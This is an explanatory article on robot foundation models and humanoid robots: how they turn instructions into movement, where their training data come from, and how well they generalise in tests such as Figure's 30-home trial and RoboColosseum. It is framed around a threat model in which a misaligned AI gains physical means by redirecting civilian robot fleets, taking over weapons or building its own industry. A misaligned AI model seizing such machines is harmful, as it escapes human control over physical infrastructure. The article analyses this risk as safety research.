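# Humanoid robots and robot foundation models: how easily could a civilian fleet be given new work?

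## What is a retaskable robot, and why would it matter to a misaligned AI?

Retasking a robot means moving it from its present job to a different one, and a robot is retaskable to the extent that this is quick and cheap. A welding arm on a car line is bolted to the floor in a fenced cell and makes the same welds on every body shell. A humanoid robot in the same plant might carry parts on Monday, and its operator could in principle tell it to stack boxes on Tuesday. Both machines run on software, but they differ in how much people have to change before the machine can do another job.

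How easily a robot can be given new work matters to factory owners, and it also matters for AI safety. A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. If such a system gained control of many civilian robots, it could use them for any work they were able to do, which might be only the work they do today or a great deal more.

### The machines and their software

A humanoid robot has a torso, two arms and a head, and is designed to work in places built for people. It may walk on legs, though many market counts also include machines on wheels. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* describes a wheeled one called Reflex, which is two metres tall and has jointed arms, pincers for hands and a pedestal instead of legs. Makers choose the human shape in the hope that one robot can be given many different jobs. In the webinar *Trends in Robotics* from Boston Dynamics,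 which makes the Atlas humanoid, product lead Aya Durbin concedes that plenty of workplaces do not need a robot with legs. But she argues that if a robot can go wherever a person goes, the company does not have to build a new one for each application.

Task-specific equipment is automation whose tooling, program and workplace all suit one job. The welding arm is the usual example. The International Federation of Robotics (2026), the industry's trade body, uses the International Organization for Standardization's definition of an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator" with three or more programmable axes. By that definition, the arm itself is multipurpose. In practice, it is limited to one job by the welding gun on its wrist, the clamps that hold each part in exactly the expected position, the program written for those positions, and the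 fence around it.

Any humanoid fleet should be compared with the industrial robots already in use. Factories had about 5 million of them in operation in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). That was 9% more than a year earlier and more than double the number seven years before. Factories installed over 600,000 during the year, 59% of them in China. According to Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark*, 59% of new robots went to handling and machine tending (moving items, and loading and unloading other machines), and only 16% to welding and soldering. Much of the work proposed for humanoids is therefore work that robot arms already do somewhere, in cells that engineers arranged for the purpose.

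Arms have not taken over the rest of the factory, mostly for economic reasons, according to Alberto Rodriguez, who directs the Atlas behaviour team at Boston Dynamics. He says a modern car plant makes about 1,000 cars a day, with five to ten models on the same line and thousands of parts in each, so special grippers and fixtures for all that variety would not be worth the money. Rodriguez has an interest in promoting the alternative, but he acknowledges that it is difficult. His long-term target is for a robot to pick a bolt out of a bowl, fit it to a driver and screw it into the underside of a car's roof, perhaps while bracing with the other hand.

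A robot's policy is the program, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into its next movements. Until a few years ago, engineers built these programs in layers, some to recognise objects in the camera image and others to plan a path for the arm. Rodriguez says that each new deployment needed experienced engineers again. A neural network can instead learn a job from demonstrations, which are recorded examples of the job done correctly, usually by a person steering the robot. A robot foundation model is a policy that developers train on broad data from many tasks, and often from many different robots, and then use or adapt for particular jobs.

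A fleet is a group of robots that belong to one maker or operator and share software, so someone can update or instruct them together. Nobody can send ten thousand welding cells new clamps overnight, but a new policy for a robot is a file. If a new job required only a new policy, one change could retask the whole fleet.

### The push since 2024

Since 2024 a group of mostly Chinese and American companies has been trying to build such machines in quantity. AgiBot and Unitree, both Chinese, shipped most of the world's humanoids in 2025, according to Chan (2026), in *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year*. J.P. Morgan lists Tesla, Figure, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics and Apptronik as the key American makers, according to The Standard's *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 by 2030 as deployment ramps*. These companies favour the phrase "general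 purpose". Figure, which describes itself as "bringing a general purpose humanoid to life", designed its second model for the workforce and its third for the home. Elon Musk used the same phrase when he introduced the concept for Tesla's robot, Optimus, in 2021, according to IEEE Spectrum's *For Better or Worse, Tesla Bot Is Exactly What We Expected* (2022), which saw nothing unique in the prototype that followed. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the company had removed its Model S and Model X lines at Fremont, California, and was installing Optimus lines in their place. Production had begun by October, according to La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica*, though this year's robots are to stay inside Tesla for testing and data collection. Chinese firms have built humanoids that run, dance and do backflips, and are now investing in software that would let the machines learn unfamiliar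 tasks. Chinese companies in this field raised 93.5 billion yuan (about $13 billion) in the first half of 2026, five times as much as a year earlier, according to Arab News' *China's robot makers have mastered the moves*.

### What a new job costs

"General purpose" states an aim and leaves out what a robot needs to take on a new job. *General-Purpose*, a glossary entry by the robot company Humanoid, describes robots that do multi-step work in homes, warehouses and clinics "without task-specific reprogramming". But a new job may require more than reprogramming, in the sense of an engineer writing code. A better measure of how easily a robot can be retasked is the time, data, hardware changes and human work it needs before it does the new job acceptably.

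Training a learned policy for a new task takes data and the time to collect it. Rodriguez compares the process at Boston Dynamics to on-the-job training. A person demonstrates the task many times, usually by teleoperation (controlling the robot directly from a distance), then corrects the robot's mistakes, and the policy improves with each round of corrections. The company repeats this process for every task. The time required varies greatly with the job and the method. DexForce, a Chinese firm that trains robots in computer-generated environments, told Arab News that it can prepare some industrial tasks for deployment in six to eight hours. This is the company's own claim about tasks it chose, so it shouldn't be taken as the typical time.

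Developers also spend heavily on data before they train a robot for any particular job. Spirit AI, another Chinese developer, has hired around 1,000 people to record everyday and industrial activities. AgiBot runs a 3,000-square-metre "data factory" in Shanghai, which the Hindustan Times describes as a set of purpose-built spaces, including a mock convenience store, where people steer robots through tasks. Developers make this investment once, in the hope that each later job will need fewer demonstrations, so it isn't strictly a cost of retasking.

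Hardware changes include changes to the workplace as well as to the robot. BMW had one of Figure's robots fetch and position sheet-metal parts for welding at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, over ten months in 2025. For the robot, BMW added safety barriers and partitions and improved the factory's 5G coverage, according to Market Business News. The robot's body also limits the work it can do. Simple pincers are cheaper than dexterous hands and good enough for many tasks, but a fleet with pincers cannot do work that needs fingers, whatever software its owner installs. Even the best robot hands are less sensitive than human ones, according to Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University interviewed by the Hindustan Times.

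Robot demonstrations can easily leave out the work that people still do. Buyers of NEO, 1X's home robot, can schedule an expert to supervise it remotely during unfamiliar or complicated chores. In two Shanghai pharmacies where robots handle orders, staff check the medicines before dispatch. A content creator in Beijing who tried a cleaning service with a helper robot told Chan that she was amazed to watch it sort shoes, but a human cleaner came with it.

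The definition depends largely on what "acceptably" means. Rodriguez says that factory lines today are 99.7% reliable, and that he does not yet have a really good answer to how humanoids will get there. He thinks all humanoids are still in the first of three phases of development, in which unreliable hardware prevents sustained work at a customer's site. A robot that does a task once on camera has a low retasking cost if a single success counts as acceptable, but its retasking cost at factory reliability is unknown.

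Only some of the costs also grow with the number of robots or sites. An operator with a thousand identical robots can collect demonstrations and train a policy once, then copy it to all of them. Barriers, radio coverage, replacement hands and on-site checking are needed again at every site or for every machine. After the first robot is given a new job, each of the next thousand may therefore cost far less or almost as much, depending on whether one-time or recurring costs make up most of the total.

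### Four kinds of novelty

Companies often report that a robot coped with something unfamiliar. Such a report means little until one knows what was unfamiliar about it. There are four possibilities, and a single test may combine several:

- A new place. The robot does a job from its training in a house, shop or factory that the training did not include.
- New objects. The job is the same, but the items differ in shape, weight or material from those in the training data, as one household's towels differ from another's.
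- A new task. The job itself is missing from the training data: the robot has carried parts and now has to stack boxes.
- A new body. The policy has to control an embodiment, meaning a particular robot body with its joints, hands and sensors, on which it has had no training.

Tests of this sort are usually called "zero-shot", meaning that the developers gave the robot no further training for the test conditions. The label doesn't specify which of the four was new. In Figure's results of September 2026, its robots completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, against 9% for a model trained without the company's dataset of human behaviour, Market Business News reports. The chores were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole chore. Figure fairly calls this zero-shot generalisation, since the robots had no training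 in those homes, but they had been trained on the same chores elsewhere. The 56% success rate is therefore evidence about new places and new objects, but not about chores the robots hadn't been trained to do.

The American start-up Generalist says that its GEN-1.5 model completed around 60% of simple tasks after viewing a demonstration of between 3 and 12 seconds. This claim bears on new tasks, but only simple ones with an example to follow. Robbyant, the robotics unit of the Chinese company Ant Group, wants one piece of software to control many makers' robots, and its training data covered 17 brands in 20 configurations. This bears on new bodies, but it doesn't show that the software would work on a configuration it wasn't trained on. Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, has proposed defining the field's breakthrough as robots completing 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar environments from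 spoken instructions. It is unclear from Arab News's report whether the tasks must also be new, which would make the test far harder.

New tasks matter more for retasking than new places or new robot bodies, and success at one task is a poor guide to success at the next. A roboticist who set out a list of "Humanoid Olympic" events in IEEE Spectrum warned against reading too much into laundry folding, because it suits present techniques very well. He thinks general-purpose robots will need techniques that nobody has invented yet. New places and new bodies matter when someone wants to move robots out of the building where they work, or to run several makers' machines with one policy.

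### Three routes to physical means

An AI system runs on computers, so it can act on the physical world only through people or machines that follow its instructions. To gain its own physical means of acting, a misaligned AI could take over weapons, build its own industry, or redirect machines that civilians already use.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that its publisher describes as rough, argues that many routes to AI takeover go through AI control of new physical infrastructure. According to the note, many of the early robots in an automated industry will be humanoid, because most of today's equipment suits human workers, but even a perfect humanoid design would take years to reach production in the millions. This industrial route can overlap with the route through civilian machines, since robots already at work could do some of the building if they were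 able to.

A misaligned AI would seem to gain little from redirecting civilian machines if each machine can do only one job. An AI that controlled every welding robot in the world could do little except weld, and only where the fences and clamps are already in place. It would seem to gain more if the same machines could carry, stack, wire and assemble wherever it sent them. Nearly all the robots now working in factories are task-specific, but the makers of humanoids say they intend theirs to do many kinds of work.

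## How does a robot foundation model turn an instruction into movement?

Many robot foundation models are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and output movements. Google built an early one, RT-2, in July 2023. The company took a language model that could also process images and trained it to generate robot actions directly (Lee, 2026, *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*). Figure, Unitree, Nvidia and the American start-up Physical Intelligence have since used VLAs too (Construction Physics, *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots*).

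Physical Intelligence has published detailed papers on two of its VLAs, π0 (2024) and π0.5 (2025). It has also released their weights, the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts, so outsiders can inspect how the models work.

### One instruction, step by step

Suppose a robot in a bedroom runs π0.5, and someone tells it to "put the towel in the basket". *π0.5*, by Black, Brown and colleagues, used robots with two arms, simple grippers, a torso that slides up and down, a wheeled base and four cameras, two of them on the wrists.

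The images and the words go first into a vision-language model, a neural network trained on pictures and text from the web. An encoder converts each patch of each image into a list of numbers in the format the model uses for words, so the images and the instruction form one sequence. The robot's joint positions go into the same sequence. The model learned from its web training to link the word "towel" to the look of a towel, so the robot's developers don't have to teach it that.

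The model then outputs a subtask, a few words naming the next step, such as "pick up the towel". This adds little to a short instruction, but if the person had asked the robot to "clean the bedroom", the model would at this stage have selected the towel from everything else on the floor. π0.5 generates the movement from the subtask, the images and the joint positions. It doesn't use the original instruction again until it generates another subtask, which it does less often than it generates movements.

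The action expert, an extra set of weights about a tenth the size of the rest, produces the movement. It outputs an action chunk, a short run of commands for the joints. In Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model, a chunk has 50 steps and lasts one second, according to the company's plain-language account, *π0.5* (2025). Each step contains 18 or 19 numbers, which set target positions for the arms, grippers and torso and target speeds for the base. One second of reaching for the towel therefore takes roughly 900 numbers.

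Simple controllers drive the motors towards those targets, pushing a joint harder the further it is from where it should be. Nothing else in the system plans a path or checks for collisions, so only the learned policy can keep the arm from hitting the bed frame.

The cameras then supply new images and the loop starts again. If the towel has slipped out of the gripper, the new images show it on the floor, and the next chunk can send the arm back down. Because one calculation produces many commands, chunks allow a large, slow network to control a robot that needs 50 commands a second. They also make the robot slower to react. If it carries out a whole chunk before it uses new images, its last command is based on images that are a second old.

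### Learning from demonstrations

π0.5 learns its movements by imitation. Each moment of a demonstration pairs what the robot's sensors registered with what the operator made the robot do next. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives a high probability to the operator's actions, given the images, the joint positions and the instruction.

Flow matching can represent several distinct ways of doing a task, which *ACG* (2025), a paper on flow-based VLAs, gives as a reason for its popularity in imitation learning. This avoids a problem with the simplest training method, which has the network output one movement and penalises its distance from the operator's. That method goes wrong when operators do the same job differently. If half of them reach for the towel's left corner and half for its right, the movement with the smallest average error is somewhere in the middle, where the gripper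 may close on nothing.

For π0, Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, combined flow matching with a vision-language model, which they believed nobody had done before for high-speed control. During training, the computer mixes a demonstrated chunk with random noise. The network has to output the direction that leads from the noise to the demonstration. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

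$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert v_\theta(A^\tau, o) - (A - \varepsilon)\rVert^2\,\right], \qquad A^\tau = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon$$

- $A$ is the demonstrated action chunk.
- $\varepsilon$ is random noise, a list of numbers as long as the chunk.
- $\tau$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mixture, from pure noise at 0 to the pure demonstration at 1.
- $A^\tau$ is the resulting noisy chunk.
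- $o$ is the observation, meaning the images, the instruction and the joint positions.
- $v_\theta$ is the network's output, and $\theta$ stands for its weights.
- The double bars with the small 2 add up the squared errors over all the numbers in the chunk, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages the result over many demonstrations, noise samples and values of $\tau$.

The π0 paper gives the target as $\varepsilon - A$, but its procedure for generating movements requires $A - \varepsilon$, which *AcrossWAM1.0* (2026) uses for the same loss.

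One number in the chunk might be the target for an elbow joint. If its value in the demonstration is 0.4 and the noise is −0.8, the correct direction is 0.4 − (−0.8) = 1.2. Halfway along, at $\tau = 0.5$, the noisy value is −0.2, and the network should still output 1.2.

When the robot is at work there is no demonstration to aim for. The computer starts from pure noise and repeatedly applies

$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^\tau + \delta\, v_\theta(A^\tau, o)$$

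where $\delta$ is the step size. π0 takes ten steps of 0.1. In the elbow example each step adds 0.12, and after ten steps the value has gone from −0.8 to 0.4. When demonstrations disagree, the early steps point somewhere between the options, and as the chunk takes shape the later ones lead to one of them. Different noise may send the gripper to the left corner or the right, but either is a movement that works.

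π0 reduces the delay from the ten steps by processing the images and words once and running only the small action expert at each step. The repeated steps still slow the robot's response, according to *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026), which proposes starting from the robot's most recent actions instead of from noise.

π0.5 doesn't use flow matching from the beginning. In its first training stage, Black and colleagues encoded movements as tokens, the same kind of unit that a language model uses for pieces of text, because this makes training faster. The model could then learn to caption pictures, name subtasks and move arms in one format. In the second stage they added the action expert and trained it with flow matching, while the rest of the model continued to practise text.

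### Slow and fast layers

In π0.5, one model names the subtasks and generates the movements. Figure's *Helix* divides that work between two networks that run at different speeds. The larger network is a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters (weights) and runs seven to nine times a second. It condenses the images and the instruction into a list of numbers called the latent vector. The smaller network has 80 million parameters and runs 200 times a second. It combines the latest vector with newer images and outputs targets for the wrists, fingers, torso and head.

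While a Helix robot reaches for the towel, the small network issues about 25 commands for every update from the large one. The small network can therefore adjust the fingers as the cloth shifts, without waiting for the large one to process the scene again. Figure trained both networks together, with a time offset between their inputs to match the delay on a real robot.

Figure trained Helix with a standard regression loss instead of flow matching. This loss penalises the distance between the network's predicted action and the operator's. In principle, Helix could therefore suffer from the averaging problem, though consistent demonstrations would reduce it. A supervisor can read the subtask that π0.5 passes between its layers, "pick up the towel", as it appears, but can't directly read the vector that Helix uses instead.

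The first Helix controlled only the upper body. About a year later Figure added the legs and a third network, which *Introducing Helix 02* calls System 0. It has 10 million parameters, runs 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot balanced while the faster of the two original networks sets targets for every joint. Lifting a load shifts a robot's balance, and a step changes what its arms can reach, so engineers used to have robots walk, stop, steady themselves and then reach. System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code for controlling the body.

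Figure trained this balance controller, System 0, entirely in simulation. The company adapted more than 1,000 hours of recorded human motion to the robot's joints and trained the controller to reproduce it in over 200,000 simulated environments at once. It varied the simulated conditions widely so that the controller would not depend on one exact version of the physics and would still work on a real robot. The controller receives joint positions and body motion, but no camera images or words.

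Google DeepMind's earlier models controlled only a humanoid's upper body for tabletop work, according to Infobae's *Gemini Robotics 2 permite el control inteligente de todo el cuerpo* (2026). The version released in July 2026 can also make a humanoid walk and crouch.

### GR00T, and models that predict video

Nvidia's early GR00T models were similar to π0. *FLARE* (2025), which borrows the design of GR00T N1, describes a network that produces action chunks by flow matching in four steps, compared with ten for π0. The main structural difference is that π0's action expert works inside the same network as the language model, while GR00T N1 has a separate network for movement that repeatedly uses the vision-language model's output. This separation makes GR00T N1 more like Helix, although Helix doesn't use flow matching.

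GR00T 2, which Nvidia presented in November 2026, differs even more from both. It predicts the next few seconds of video and the movements needed to produce them, and the robot then carries out those movements, according to Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026). For the towel, the model would generate images of the gripper closing on the cloth and lifting it, along with the matching joint commands. Nvidia calls this a world action model and built it on Cosmos, its simulation platform. The same core model works with simple grippers, five-fingered hands and humanoids, and small modules convert its output into motor commands for each body, according to iXBT's *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026). Nvidia plans to release the weights in December 2026.

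Other developers are building world action models, and according to Construction Physics it is probably too early to tell whether VLAs will remain the main design. With either design, the robot receives images and an instruction and carries out a short run of commands. The designs differ more in what the model can learn from.

### Where the training data come from

Developers can start training a language model on text that people have already written, such as web pages, because text is also what the model produces. A robot policy produces joint commands, and people leave no record of those when they fold laundry or pack boxes. A photograph of a folded towel shows the result, and written instructions describe the steps, but neither shows how the joints moved. Even a perfect recording from one robot only partly suits another with longer arms or different hands.

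The gap in scale is large. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on 300 billion tokens, according to Lee. Physical Intelligence's own dataset for π0 had 903 million time steps, from about 10,000 hours of robot operation, and the company believed this was by far the most anyone had used in a robot learning experiment. The comparison is rough because tokens and time steps are different units.

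Teleoperation gives the most direct data, because the robot records its own sensor readings and commands while a person steers it. Each hour of data takes at least an hour of a person's time and an hour on a robot. Figure used about 500 hours to train the first Helix. To label the recordings, Figure prompted a vision-language model with short clips to generate the instruction that would have led to the action shown.

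Developers also pool data across robots. Black and colleagues trained π0 on their own data from seven robot configurations and 68 tasks, plus a public collection from 22 robots. To fit them all into one model, they gave every robot a command list as long as the most complex robot's and filled the unused places with zeros. π0.5 depends even more on data from other sources. Only about 400 hours of its training data came from mobile robots doing chores in homes, and 97.6% of the examples in the first training stage came from elsewhere, including fixed arms, laboratory robots and captioned pictures from the web. When Physical Intelligence left out the data from other robots, performance fell significantly.

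In simulation, a developer can run thousands of robots at once, and a fall damages no hardware. Writing for Nvidia, Docca notes in *Practice Makes Precise* (2026) that researchers have long used simulation to teach robots to walk. They are now applying it to finer work, such as aligning gears and connecting cables. Language models can help build the simulations. DeepMind's general model Gemini 4 Argon created thousands of them from real camera data for Gemini Robotics 2.5, the company's newest robot model, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*.

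Video of people is the closest thing robotics has to the text on the web, and companies now train on very large amounts of it. Nvidia trained GR00T 2 on 402,730 hours of video from head-mounted cameras worn by people at work, 10,184 hours from hand-held grippers and 23,500 hours of teleoperation. Human video made up about 92% of the total. Dyna Robotics (2026) and Nature Will (2026) each claim more than a million hours for their newest models, DYNA-2 and Natura-1. Dyna equates its million hours to roughly 170 years of waking life. By that measure, π0's 10,000 hours of robot data equal less than two years.

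Developers want video of people to supply the variety that robot recordings lack. It shows many more homes and workplaces, the order in which people do things, and how cloth or liquid behaves when handled. It doesn't contain a robot's joint commands, and it can't show how hard a hand is pressing. Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) describes one way around the missing commands, which is to treat people as another kind of robot body and use their hand positions as the actions. This helped more as the earlier robot data became more diverse, so the human video supplemented the robot data rather than replacing it. World action models offer another way, since part of their task is to predict the next frames, which any video contains.

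Poor recordings can be useful too if the model can distinguish them from good ones. Physical Intelligence labels the training data for π0.7, its newest named model, with the speed and quality of each attempt (*π0.7*, 2026). When the robot is working, an operator can then ask for fast, high-quality behaviour. The model also accepts a picture of how the scene should look at the end of a step, which a separate model can generate.

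### A language model with the robot as a tool

A language model can also control a robot without ever outputting joint commands. Developers give a general model a list of functions it can call, much as a chatbot can call a calculator or a search engine. One function might return a camera image, another might move the gripper to a point, and another might run a programmed or learned grasping skill. To put the towel in the basket, the language model would request an image, locate the towel, call the grasping function and check a new image before calling the next function. It could also write a short program that makes these calls in order. Nvidia uses the term "agentic robotics" for systems in which general AI models write code for robots, according to Docca.

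Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER 2 (ER stands for "embodied reasoning") combines this design with a VLA. It plans a job in several steps, talks to people and can call Google Search or user-defined functions, but it hands the movement to a VLA, according to Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*. It then tracks progress until the job is finished. Gemini Robotics 2.5 keeps separate models for planning and movement.

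Nvidia has similarly paired GR00T 2 with a reasoning model, which breaks a long job into stages and can mark on the camera image where the robot should grip an object and where it should put it. This reasoning takes time, and in a waste-sorting test the robot waited more than seven seconds on average between decisions, Infobae reports. ER 2 can reduce such pauses by planning the next step while the robot is still carrying out the current one.

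This design lets a robot use whatever the language model learned from text, including how a laundry is organised or which chemicals to keep apart, without extra robot training. But the plan can use only the movements that the functions provide, so a robot with no function for gripping wet cloth cannot hang up the washing.

### What a new job changes

Sometimes an operator can give a robot a new task by changing only the instruction. A robot that can put a towel in a basket may also put a shirt there when told to, if its model has learned the movements and can recognise the objects.

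People can also supply the missing steps in words. Physical Intelligence asked a robot running π0.7 to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a job for which the company had collected no demonstrations. The robot did part of the job from the instruction alone, and did much better when a person talked it through each step. The company then used those spoken steps to fine-tune the part of the system that names subtasks, after which the robot could work through the job without a coach. Nobody had to steer its arms, because the model could already produce the movements the job required.

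If the robot lacks a movement, developers usually have to fine-tune the policy on demonstrations of the new job. For π0, the simplest tasks took about five hours of data and the most complex took 100 hours or more. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), which announces a service for outside developers, describes a cycle much like the one at Boston Dynamics. Developers test the trained model on the robot and use its failures to decide what to record next. The failures can be as specific as a garment that arrives inside out. The robot maker Almond spent four days on this cycle to get its robot to smooth the rough edges of small metal spacers.

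Nvidia reports that GR00T 2 needs much less data and computing to learn a task. Five demonstrations came to less than three minutes of data, and fine-tuning took about half an hour on one gaming graphics card. But Nvidia chose its 50 test tasks from those on which the model had already exceeded 80% success after five demonstrations, so we can't infer from these figures how much data or computing an arbitrary new job would need.

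Some jobs need broader training data and perhaps new hardware. Figure's third robot, Figure 03, has palm cameras and fingertip touch sensors that the earlier ones lacked, and the company had to train a new policy, Helix 02, to use them. Moving a model to a different body also takes training, although Google DeepMind says Gemini Robotics 2 can adapt to a new two-armed robot within hours.

Much of the system can stay the same when the job changes. The robot can keep its body if its hands can hold the objects used in the new work. Developers can fine-tune the same pretrained model for laundry or for packing boxes, producing a new set of weights for each job to load onto the same robot. Helix 02's balance controller has no input that identifies the job, so switching from towels to boxes shouldn't by itself require a new controller. But a heavy box pulls a robot off balance far more than a towel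 does, so a controller that learned from human motion would need testing with such loads before anyone relied on it.

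## Can today's robots do work they were not trained for?

Today's robots can sometimes do work they were not trained for, but much less reliably than trained work. They do best when the job is familiar and only the room and the objects are new, but even then Figure's humanoid finished only slightly more than half of its attempts. When people make up tasks on the spot, the models that outsiders have tested finish at most 13% of attempts at any type of task. Some companies report robots doing jobs that were not in the training data, but these jobs were mostly short or ones that a person talked the robot through.

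### Familiar chores in unfamiliar homes

In April 2025, Physical Intelligence tested its π0.5 model in homes that were not in the training data. Black and colleagues thought the biggest challenge in robotics was doing even a simple task correctly in a new setting or with new objects, rather than agility or dexterity. In an unfamiliar kitchen, they told the robot to close the cabinets, put items in a drawer, wipe up a spill and put the dishes in the sink. The training data included chores in other homes, so this tested whether the robot could do familiar work in a new place.

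Figure ran a larger test with a humanoid in September 2026. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in its third robot, Figure 03, with a new model called Helix 2.5. The robot had three chores, and Figure fixed the scoring rules in advance. Infobae lists them:

- Tidying the living room. The robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, with a limit of one minute per toy.
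- Folding towels. The four corners of each towel had to end up within about an inch of each other, with a limit of three minutes per towel.
- Making the bed. The pillows and both corners of the duvet had to reach the top third of the bed, with the fabric smooth. The limit was one minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet.

Figure's robot completed 237 of 420 attempts at chores, or 56%, according to Леви, in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. Figure used one fixed set of weights per chore in all 30 homes. It counted an attempt as a failure if the robot only partly finished the chore or if a person intervened for safety. If the attempts were independent, the sampling error would be about five percentage points either way. But attempts in the same home share its furniture and layout, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

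Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, announced that the robots were "doing tasks without any new training". The robots had no new training for the 30 homes, but Figure had already fine-tuned the model for each chore on data from other places, as 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* points out. Figure set the toys, towels and bedding aside before the experiments, and used an AI model and human reviewers to check that none of them appeared in the fine-tuning data.

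Before the fine-tuning, Figure had pretrained Helix 2.5 on Index, its collection of video of people's everyday activities, gathered through a phone app and wearable cameras. As a control, Figure trained a second model with the same design, chore data and settings, but without Index. That model completed about 9% of its attempts (Леви gives 8.3%). Only the pretraining differed, so the gap is good evidence that video of people helped the robot cope with new homes and objects.

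Index may also have included a lot of video of the test chores. Figure reports that no single chore made up more than 1.90% of the collection, but 腾讯科技 reports that the collection grows by about 35 minutes of video every second, or roughly 50,000 hours a day. At that rate, 1.9% of one day's video would be more than 900 hours of people doing one chore.

The trial also suggests that a robot may not need new demonstrations for each home it works in. Figure compared Helix 2.5 with an earlier Helix 02 policy for the same chore. Figure had trained the earlier policy on data from the test location. Helix 2.5 matched its success rate with half as much chore data, none of it from the test homes. Having to record new demonstrations in every house would make a large fleet of home robots very expensive.

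In a separate experiment, Figure trained four models on different-sized portions of Index, the largest eight times the size of the smallest. With each doubling of the data, the model's error in predicting movements fell by a regular amount, and Figure accurately forecast the largest model's error before training it. This is encouraging for Figure, which plans to collect more video. But the experiment measured prediction error rather than finished chores, so we can't infer from it how much video it would take to raise 56% to the reliability a household would want.

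All these numbers come from Figure, and nobody has independently peer-reviewed them, according to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*. Adcock posted four hours of video from the homes. Viewers can judge how the robot works, but they can't check how Figure selected the homes or scored the failures. Figure also says it has not solved general humanoid robotics.

Robot policies usually cope better with a change in lighting or background than with a change in the camera's viewpoint or in the starting positions of the robot and objects, according to a review of earlier benchmarks in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026). So a robot may fail in its own kitchen after someone knocks its camera, even if it works well in a kitchen with different wallpaper. Liao and colleagues add that researchers usually run fewer than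 15 trials per task and vary only a few conditions, which can hide such failures.

### Tasks made up on the spot

RoboColosseum, a testing network whose founders include a laboratory at the National University of Singapore, provides much broader evidence from outside the robot companies. In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report results from 17 September to 28 October 2026. They hired up to 30 full-time operators to run robots in offices, libraries, parks, homes, food courts and factories in Singapore, Malaysia and China.

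They tested five VLAs: π0.5, Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, MolmoAct2, G0.5 and LingBot-VLA v2. They also tested three general language models: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7.

In the study's Open Track, an operator thinks of a task that the robot could feasibly do with the objects at hand and writes an instruction for it. Two systems then attempt the task in turn, on the same robot with the same setup. The operator scores both attempts without knowing which system made which. The study includes 5,699 of these comparisons, each on a different task, at 124 sites. RoboArena, an earlier network of the same kind, made 612 comparisons on a single type of robot arm.

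A system that happened to get easy tasks would look better than it is. To correct for this, Nguyen and colleagues rank the systems with a Rasch model, which comes from intelligence and attainment testing:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_p - \beta_t)}}$$

Here $\theta_p$ is the ability of system $p$ and $\beta_t$ is the difficulty of task $t$. A system has a 50% chance of success when its ability equals the task's difficulty, 73% when its ability is one unit higher, and 5% when it is three units lower. The model estimates both quantities from all the results together. A task's estimated difficulty goes up when both systems fail at it and down when both succeed.

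A system that ranks high did better than the others on comparable tasks, but it may still fail most of the time. None of the eight systems succeeded in more than 13% of its attempts in any of the six task categories, which were picking and placing, stacking and arranging, opening and closing, changing an object's orientation, handling soft materials, and using tools or controls. MolmoAct2 had the highest estimated score among the VLAs in every category, yet its success rates were 6% to 13%.

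The operators rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 10. The systems succeeded in 30.7% of attempts at tasks rated 1 to 4, but in only 0.4% of attempts at tasks rated 9 or 10. In failed attempts, average progress through the task fell from 56.6% for the easiest tasks to 3.5% for the hardest, so robots that failed at hard tasks usually did so near the start.

These ratings are an imperfect measure of difficulty. The operators recorded them along with the results, so watching a robot fail may have made a task seem harder. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that the mix of tasks and robots differs between difficulty levels, which could explain part of the decline.

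It is hard to tell how many of the tasks were new. The places and most of the objects almost certainly were, but the VLAs had trained on data from the same types of robot. Nobody had trained any system for the operator's particular task, but many requests probably resembled ones in the training data. The study's guide to task categories includes "pick up the apple" and "open the drawer" among its typical instructions, and robot datasets contain many examples of picking things up and opening them. The low scores therefore partly reflect failures at familiar kinds of work under unfamiliar conditions.

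We can't rank Figure's model against the others by comparing 56% with 13%, because Figure had fine-tuned its model on three chores it had chosen, whereas the RoboColosseum operators could ask for anything feasible.

The study has further limits. All five VLAs are open models, and none of the newest company models (Helix 2.5, π0.7 or Generalist's GEN-1.5) took part. MolmoAct2 may have had an advantage in the Open Track, because several of its developers worked on RoboColosseum and the MolmoAct2 project supplied the VLAs' training data for two of the three robot types in the rankings. Blind scoring stops operators from favouring a model, but it doesn't remove the benefit of familiar data.

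### General language models against VLAs

The three language models were not fine-tuned for these robots and received no demonstrations or task-specific prompts. At each step, the model received the current camera images, the joint positions, the instruction and a fixed description of the robot. It then chose a target position for every joint, and ordinary software moved the arm to those positions. Each trial allowed up to 30 of these steps.

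Nguyen and colleagues gave the language models no ready-made skills such as grasping, so the models had to work out from pictures which joint angles would bring the gripper to the object.

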